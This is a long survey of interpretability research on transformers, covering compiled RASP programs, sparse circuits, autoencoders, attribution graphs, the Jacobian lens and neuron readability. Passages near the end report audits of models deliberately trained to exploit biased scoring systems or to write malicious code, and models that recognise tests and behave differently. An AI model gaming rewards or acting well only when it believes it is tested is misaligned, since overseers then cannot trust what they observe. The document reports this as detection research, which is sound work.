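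### What an exact specification made possible

The specification of modular addition fits on one line, and researchers could compare the network with it on every possible input. It also helped them decide what to look for before they examined any weights, because mathematicians had long used waves to study addition on a circle and matrices to study permutations. Stander and colleagues list these advantages and still call the work "quite challenging". The specification determined the right answers but not the method, and the Clock and Pizza algorithms both meet it.

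As in any trained network, nobody had given the weights a meaning or made the parts readable, but training partly did both. The training included weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, which favoured using a few clean frequencies over memorising thousands of answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, but retraining it from different random starting values can produce a different network. When Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks this way, the networks learned different sets of matrices. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another, even if both have the same design and training data.

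Researchers knew the correct answers but had no ground truth for the network's algorithm. The closest they could come to recompiling was to replace neurons with formulas and run the network again. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) already uses the waves in such a network as ground truth for testing another interpretability tool. This seems reasonable because many researchers have found the waves independently, but it would be less reasonable for the steps between them.

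The researchers built the networks they studied, so they could keep them simple. Nanda and colleagues used a single layer and left out layer normalisation, a standard component. They still had to do a lot of manual work, and their measures of training progress apply only to this task. A network that adds numbers modulo 113 has no practical use, so the research had no paying customers. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, funded Gross and colleagues, and grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy supported members of Wu's team.

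## Transformers whose program is known

Researchers can test a decompiler by compiling a program themselves and comparing the decompiler's output with the source. A trained network has no source, but researchers can test an interpretability tool in the same way by writing a program, turning it into a network, and checking whether the tool recovers the program.

### A language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

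| RASP | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` | Supply the input and the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on | Embeddings |
| Elementwise operations, such as `tokens == "x"` | Compute a new value at each position from values already there | Feed-forward layers, made of neurons |
| `select` | Chooses, for each position, which positions to read | Attention pattern |
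| `aggregate` | Averages a value over the chosen positions | Output of attention |

This short program computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x   = indicator(tokens == "x")        # 1 for x, 0 otherwise
prevs  = select(indices, indices, <=)    # this position and earlier ones
result = aggregate(prevs, is_x)          # average of is_x over them
```

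For the input `xacx`, `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. The other two lines correspond to this attention pattern, in which each row shows how much weight one position gives to the others:

| Position | x | a | c | x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (x) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (a) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 (c) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 (x) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A transformer produces such a row by computing a score $s_{ij}$ for each pair of positions and converting the scores into weights that add up to 1:

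$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

If the selected positions all have the same score and the others have a much lower one, the selected positions share the weight equally.

Because attention can only average, counting takes an extra step. To find the length $n$ of a sequence, a RASP program puts 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else. The average is $1/n$, which a feed-forward layer can turn into $n$. RASP also has a built-in operation, `selector_width`, that counts how many positions each position selects. If each position selects the tokens identical to its own, the result for `hello` is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

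RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a good language model in RASP or any other programming language.

Training does not always find a program that a transformer can run. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on tasks they had solved in RASP, the networks only occasionally arrived at the same solution. For one counting task, they also trained the network's attention patterns to match the program's, and the network reached 99.9 per cent accuracy with attention that closely resembled the program's. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP meant to cover only what transformers learn easily.

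### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler from RASP to transformer weights at Google DeepMind. It first translates RASP into an intermediate language, much as a C compiler goes through assembly:

1. Tracr draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length of the input are fixed.
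2. It turns each elementwise operation into neurons and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
3. It assigns the parts to layers, so that every value is ready before another part needs it.
4. It gives each variable its own place in the residual stream and writes out the weights.

The program above becomes a network with 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and the result. The first feed-forward layer writes `is_x`, and the second attention layer writes the result. The first attention layer and the last feed-forward layer do nothing, and exist only because Tracr always alternates the two kinds, starting with attention. All 14 numbers have names, which do the same job as the symbol information in a binary. A researcher can use them to check whether a tool for locating `is_x` has found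 the right number.

Trained networks are less tidy, and often seem to squeeze many features into few dimensions. Lindner and colleagues imitated this by training a matrix to compress the residual stream, keeping the other weights fixed. The x-counting program worked as well as before with only six dimensions. The compressed network mostly kept separate dimensions for the variables it needed, and dropped the inputs that recorded whether a token was a, b or c.

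With a second program, which sorts numbers, a little training to compress the network was enough to make the program an inaccurate description of it. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They differed even though the researchers had trained the network to match the original's layers as well as its answers. Tracr had represented each token's destination with a separate on-off value for every possible position, but the compressed network apparently used a single number.

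### Networks trained to follow a program

*InterpBench* (2024) avoids this problem by using the program during training. It contains 86 small transformers with learned weights but known circuits. The method pairs each variable in a program with a part of the network. During training, it takes that part's value from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another. It trains the network's output to change as the program's would if the variable were swapped in the same way. A stricter form of the method also requires the output to stay the same when any part outside the circuit is swapped. Only the stricter form produced networks that implemented the circuits correctly.

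Researchers can use these networks to compare tools that search for circuits automatically. One tool, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. It was much better at finding the true circuits than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to switch parts of the network off. ACDC did about as well as a form of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection.

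Without known circuits, researchers could have compared these methods only by whether the resulting circuits preserved the network's behaviour. But each InterpBench network runs a single small program, while a language model uses the same weights for many tasks. InterpBench is therefore an easy test, and a method that fails it probably won't work on a language model. Lindner and colleagues similarly call tests on Tracr networks a "minimum bar".

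### From weights back to a program

Tracr also makes it possible to train a decompiler, because it can produce any number of programs together with their weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) uses one neural network to translate the weights of another back into RASP. Such a decompiler learns from weights that follow Tracr's conventions, which the weights of ordinarily trained transformers don't follow. Conventional decompilers have a milder form of this problem with code from an unfamiliar compiler.

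Friedman and colleagues instead changed the networks. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) describes their Transformer Programs as transformers with constraints that still allow ordinary training. Software can then convert the trained network into a readable program. Training finds this program, but only within the forms that the researchers allowed.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters and predict their output without running them. The model saw a different network at every training step, so it had to calculate the output. When it had to work through a block of neurons in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45 per cent, a score it could get by copying the block's input and ignoring the weights. The researchers then split the work into five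 passes, one for each multiplication by a set of weights, and left the remaining steps to ordinary code. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99 per cent.

That is an accurate simulation, but it doesn't produce a program that a person can read. It also required special training, and the networks were tiny.

### General-purpose models as readers

In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT, reported that a general-purpose model could read weights with no such training. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as text, and Astra, without any tools, named the game as Breakout with 99 per cent confidence. In another experiment, Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights of a small Qwen language model and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

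The results are real, but some show less understanding of trained weights than they seem to. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) points out that the game networks had inputs with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", each tied to a square of the game's grid. Three lines of Python turn the first layer into a map of the game, and a person could recognise the paddle along the bottom row. Willison repeated one of the MIT examples with a much smaller model in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026).

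In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorts the experiments by the strength of their evidence. The Qwen model often got stuck repeating itself, and the edit mainly stopped this, cutting the share of answers that ran into the length limit from 93 to 33 per cent. Astra had used code and up to 50 trial runs to find the edit. It also wrote game-playing networks from scratch, but it designed an algorithm and compiled it into weights, which doesn't require understanding trained weights. Maier finds better evidence in an experiment on three small language models, where Astra looked for attention heads that copy earlier text. Its answers matched the measured ones in all three models, with no false positives. Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered its users. After the researchers let it see attention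 patterns on texts of its choice, it picked the right model in three of three pairs, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, removed the labels. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights on five public datasets and gave all the weights to another model, Claude Opus 5.5, as text. The model had no tools and could not run the network. These are some of its answers:

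| What the network had learned to classify | Its test accuracy | Opus 5.5's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: vehicles and animals | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Japanese characters | 98% | Handwritten digits | 80% |
| Cats and dogs | 88% | Real and AI-generated photographs | 30% |
| Fast food | 55% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite images (question reworded) | 99.6% | Animals from CIFAR-10 | 70% |

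Most of the wrong answers name a more famous dataset. For the satellite network, for example, Opus 5.5 correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, which stood for trees. But it called that output "frog", one of the animal classes in CIFAR-10.

Ahmed renumbered the outputs of the CIFAR-10 network to test how much Opus 5.5 relied on remembering the order of the classes. Ahmed moved the vehicles from outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 in the standard order to 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Opus 5.5 found the four outputs that belonged together at their new numbers, so it had read the weights. But it named the classes from the standard order and misidentified all nine pairs it interpreted, for example taking automobile and truck for deer and horse.

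Opus 5.5 also correctly calculated from the weights of one network that training had stopped after about three steps. It read the first and last layers closely but, by its own account, only sampled the middle ones, where the network combines simple patterns into recognisable objects.

Ahmed ran most of these tests once, on a single model, and doesn't claim to refute the MIT results. Tracing 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be too much for any reader, and a model that could write code to follow the middle layers might do far better. But the renumbering test shows why researchers need to control the answer. Opus 5.5 named all ten classes correctly on the standard network, and nobody could have told from that alone where the names came from.

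### Sparse transformers

The networks discussed so far either run a program that somebody wrote or have to be understood in whatever form training produced. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took an intermediate approach at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They let training find the algorithm but restricted its form. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

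The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For every task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86 per cent. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model equally good at predicting code.

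One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar parts) and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. The first feed-forward layer computes two values at each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value from it. The sign determines which mark the model writes.

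Leaving aside the exact numbers, the circuit could be a RASP program:

```
is_quote = 1 for either opening mark, 0 otherwise
kind     = 1 for a double mark, -1 for a single one, 0 otherwise
result   = aggregate(select(is_quote, 1, ==), kind)
```

Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary for the task. When they froze every node outside a circuit at its average value over the training data, the model could still do the task. When they froze only the nodes in the circuit, performance dropped sharply. They say that full confidence would take a stricter test, since a node's average value can itself affect the result.

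A second circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two, let researchers predict some of the model's mistakes. The circuit marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the tokens so far, as the x-counting program does. A high average indicates a nested list, but the average also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets give 0.2 after ten tokens and only 0.02 after a hundred, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives after ten. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. The researchers could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting a comment with unmatched opening brackets before the list.

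Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, and each took about a day's work. They had chosen the tasks because they looked simple. Some circuits were more separate from the rest of the model than others. The parts of the quotation circuit had 41 connections in all, 9 of them within the circuit, while the six main channels in the bracket circuit had 283. Gao and colleagues think someone might have found the quotation circuit just by reading the weights, but probably not the bracket circuit.

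A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model.

### Whether ordinary networks work the same way

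Like a program compiled without optimisation, a sparse model is easier to follow but slower, and it differs from the version that people use. A compiler ensures that the optimised and unoptimised versions of a program do the same thing, but there is no similar guarantee that a sparse and a dense network use the same algorithm, even if they predict text equally well.

Some evidence suggests that they do. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long nested lists, as expected from the sparse model's circuit. Sparse and dense models had trouble predicting largely the same tokens. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's value for the kind of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge to the dense model, which then became much more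 likely to write a single mark where the text called for a double one. A similar experiment on the ends of lines of code had a weaker effect.

These findings concern small models and simple tasks. A successful change through a bridge shows that the dense model represents and uses the kind of quotation mark, but the rest of its computation could still differ from the sparse model's. Matching answers would not rule this out, because compression alone changed the Tracr sorting network's original encoding while preserving its answers.

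Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to scale to the largest models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of the same ability, and they consider it infeasible to train a readable frontier model this way or to explain an existing one completely. They had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case training with less computing power would not help.

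They see two ways to make the work useful anyway. Researchers could build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and collect patterns to look for in larger ones. Reverse engineers do something similar when they recognise a familiar routine in a new binary. This would work only if the same patterns recur in dense models, and the bracket circuit is encouraging but isolated evidence that they do. Alternatively, researchers could connect a sparse model to a frontier model for one narrow behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. That would take fewer resources, but they would have to know in advance which behaviour to examine.

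## Large language models

Gao and colleagues explained circuits in models they had deliberately kept sparse. The language models behind commercial chatbots have no such restriction, so researchers have to study them as they are. For years most of the field assumed that the neurons of such a model were too tangled to read, and trained a second network to untangle them. In 2026 several researchers argued that most neurons had been readable all along.

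### More features than neurons

A layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, but a text can be about almost anything. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Take a layer with two neurons and three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$u_A = (1,\ 0) \qquad u_B = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad u_C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

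If only A is present, the activations of the two neurons are (1, 0). Multiplying them by each direction gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features show up at half strength. The arrangement works well only when few features are present at once. This is plausible for language, since most sentences have nothing to do with features such as Dallas or rabbits. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have room for many directions that overlap much less than these.

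Neither neuron in the example means anything by itself. The first, for instance, rises with A and falls with B and C. Researchers call a neuron with several seemingly unrelated meanings polysemantic, and superposition would explain why such neurons are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that there are other possible explanations. For example, a network with two features and two neurons could represent the features as directions at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

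### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate features from a layer's activations $h$. An encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $f$, with one number per feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e) \qquad\qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to reduce

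$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favours reconstructing each activation from few features, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The autoencoder learns the features without anyone specifying them in advance.

In the example above, an autoencoder that had learned the three directions would represent (1, 0) as A alone and rebuild it exactly, but it would rebuild (0.5, 0.87) at only half its size. With room for a fourth feature, it could avoid this error by adding one for "A and B together", which would also incur a smaller penalty than two active features. The reconstruction would then be perfect, but it would use a feature that the original network didn't have. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has divided the activations correctly.

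Features also need names. Neuronpedia, a public website, has a page for feature 8970 of an autoencoder trained on one layer of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The page draws on 16,384 text samples of 128 tokens each, and another AI model labeled the feature "clamping".

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) reports that language models usually predicted text much less well when the output of one of the best autoencoders of the time replaced the original activations at a single layer. They did only about as well as models trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit takes autoencoders at several layers, which could reduce performance further. Nanda replied that converting such losses into computing power is hard to get right, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

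### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's attribution graphs were an attempt to show this for one prompt at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One prompt asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered Austin. It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers proceeded as follows:

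1. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, with 30 million features across all layers. Few of these are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning.
2. For this prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns into the substitute. They also added "error nodes", which contain whatever the substitute gets wrong.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and dropped the weak contributions.
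4. They sorted features with related meanings into groups by hand and named the groups.

In simplified form, the result is:

```
Dallas  ──> Texas ─────────┐
                           ├──> say Austin
capital ──> say a capital ─┘
Dallas  ──────────────────────> say Austin   (shortcut)
```

The model apparently computed the state as an intermediate step and, at the same time, used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

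Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested the graph by changing the original model. They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects.

| Change to Claude 3.5 Haiku | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names another state's capital |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
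| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers Sacramento |

The last test is the most convincing, because removing a part can break a computation in many ways, but little other than an intermediate step for the state would explain the answer "Sacramento". Some of the other results were guaranteed to match the graph, because the method holds activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, whatever the model would have done. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the answer.

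They used the same method on a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the likely last word of the second line, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the substitute model may have lacked the necessary features.

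The graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Because they copy the attention patterns, which determine the words the model draws on at each point, they can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". Nobody can interpret the error nodes either. The decompiler dcc also failed to turn some routines into C, but it printed their assembly, which a patient reader could still follow.

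### Simple baselines, random networks and planted flaws

A tool may give interesting results and still be worse than something simpler. The usual comparison for autoencoders is a linear probe, a single direction $w$ that researchers fit to labelled examples:

$$\text{score} = w^\top h + b$$

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared autoencoders with linear probes on recognising harmful requests, and the probes performed better. In a talk, *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda described autoencoders as "losing to dumb baselines like linear probes". Nanda didn't want the field to abandon them but wanted less research that took their value for granted. Nanda also mentioned that they seemed to be the best method available for one use, suggesting hypotheses about social-science data. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*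 that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering.

Probes have an advantage in this comparison because somebody has already decided what to look for and collected examples of it. An autoencoder might find something that nobody thought to label, which makes it more useful for exploring, but there are then no labels to check the finding against.

Researchers can partly check whether a tool finds things that aren't there by running it on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such tests to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found areas that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive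 by chance. Sparse autoencoders, probes and even some causal tests have likewise produced plausible explanations of random networks.

One possible reason is that the text already consists of many overlapping features, which random weights largely preserve. An autoencoder may then find a real property of the text, such as a topic, that is no evidence of what training added to the network. Only some features from a trained model are artefacts of this kind, but the usual summary scores often don't show which. Programmers made a similar mistake with profilers when they assumed a list of slow functions was correct because it was plausible. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives.

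Autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different features. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained them on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. With about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features. It is therefore hard to maintain that either run found the single correct set of features for the model. The other 70 per cent are not necessarily wrong, since two maps of a city can show different streets and both be accurate.

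Autoencoders have done better in audits, where researchers secretly train a flaw into a model and ask others to find it. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit errors in the scoring system used in its training. Three teams discovered this, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversation with the model. The fourth had no access to the weights or the training data. The experiment shows that autoencoders can help an investigation, but not how much they helped, because the successful teams had other ways to find the answer.

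An audit of this sort provides ground truth, much as the slowdowns that Burchell and Marr inserted into Java programs did. It is easier than real work in one respect, because the auditors know there is something to find, whereas someone checking a new commercial model has to decide when to stop looking.

### Words that a model might say

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). It measures which words an activation in the middle of the model tends to make more likely, immediately or later in the text.

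A Jacobian is a table of small effects. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the table records how much each number in the last layer changes when one of these changes slightly. On a single text, the table mixes a general tendency with whatever that text happens to require. The researchers therefore averaged over a thousand texts, all positions $t$ in them and all later positions $t'$:

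$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's last step gives every word a score, and the researchers read the highest-scoring words. When they asked the model Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other inputs, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or an instruction hidden in search results.

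Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the activations that can be made by adding up a small number of the directions belonging to words. They compare it to the "global workspace", a neuroscientific theory in which the brain makes only a few of the things it processes widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The J-space holds only a small part of the model's activity, and more of the model's weights seem to read from and write to its directions than to other directions.

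The paper acknowledges limits to its comparison with the brain. Information in the brain's workspace circulates in loops, while a transformer passes it through its layers once for each token. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists who work on the theory, finds several close similarities, discusses their limits and proposes further tests. The two had seen drafts of the paper, and Anthropic's researchers added some findings in response to their questions. For interpretability, it matters less whether the J-space resembles a brain than whether changing it has the effects the theory predicts.

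One experiment supports this part of the theory. If the model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say something in one situation should change how it behaves in others. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement.

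The lens also helped in audits. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to get high scores from a biased scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. In some tests of other behaviour, it showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed the representations behind these words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well, so its original answers alone would have given a developer too optimistic a view.

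A reading is a list of single words, so people must do much of the interpretation themselves. "Bias" could mean a flaw the model exploits or one it has detected and avoids. Many concepts take more than one token, and readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Three months later, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions had contributed very noisy values to the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a table to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It was better than the original lens at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

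### A second look at neurons

Some researchers kept studying neurons after others had given up on them. Transluce, a research laboratory, published automatic descriptions of the neurons in a Llama model in 2024, and in November 2025 it showed that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. A 26,000-word essay by Nick Cammarata started a much wider debate in October 2026. Cammarata had worked with Olah on the early research into neurons and had since joined Goodfire, an interpretability company.

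In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its first evidence for superposition. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape that the two share. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah also found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if it were being stored there for later use. When Cammarata looked again, he found that no later neuron recovered the car feature from that combination.

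Almost nobody could interpret the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames its architecture, because when the same network was given later improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Versions ranging 300-fold in size were also broadly readable. Small versions used a single neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. Superposition would instead predict that a network short of neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated things.

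Cammarata reports preliminary counts from Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this type of model multiplies two values, so its output can be negative as well as positive, and the essay counts these two "poles" separately. About 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many of the odd cases came from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new jobs from its original one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

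In 2023, by contrast, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. The models and tools improved after that, but the standard also changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict reader could count as three things.

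In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied more systematic evidence from another Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only some of its groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the groups chosen for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers then had AI agents write a description of each neuron studied and gave it to another model. Using the description, that model distinguished passages the neuron would respond to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Its simulation of a neuron's strong activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

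The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text for comparison. The description "American states" would be wrong for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, but it would still distinguish passages about Colorado from almost any random passage. The simulation is the better test because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron responds, not just which topic it responds to. However, it covers only strong activations, and errors that are tolerable for one neuron might add up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once.

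*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them respond. It reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases sampled. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) proposes a compromise that fits this result. A model may well use something like superposition in the residual stream, which has to carry information between all the layers, but avoid it in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. This could reconcile the older evidence that activations are tangled with the newer evidence that neurons are readable.

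### Naming a part and explaining a behaviour

Critics of the essay mostly objected to what people concluded from it. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the replies that MIT Technology Review collected. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and did not think it made the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall situation much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

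Cammarata's 90 per cent is the share of neurons whose job a person can name, while Hilton's 0.01 per cent refers to how much people understand about how the model works. Nobody has an agreed measure of that understanding, so Hilton's figure is best read as "almost nothing". A model could have a good label on every neuron and still be nearly as mysterious as before, just as a list of all the functions in a program doesn't explain why it crashes.

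In one of Shone and Dunlap's examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when this neuron responds doesn't mention John, so it leaves out the neuron's effect on the output. The neuron appears to have two functions when judged by its inputs but only one when judged by its output. Explaining how the model answers either question also requires finding the other neurons involved. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to the fact.

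The number of parts involved is also large. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9 per cent rise in loss from Goodfire's paper as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to stay within it. The table shows the four families of ordinary, dense models:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
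| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma's case, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. An explanation of one token in the largest Gemma model might therefore have to account for 286,000 neurons. That number is probably too high for most purposes, because predicting text well takes a lot of grammar and general knowledge that may be irrelevant to a particular question. Readable neurons could also help researchers recognise parts they can skip, as experts do with a binary, even if reading them explained nothing by itself.

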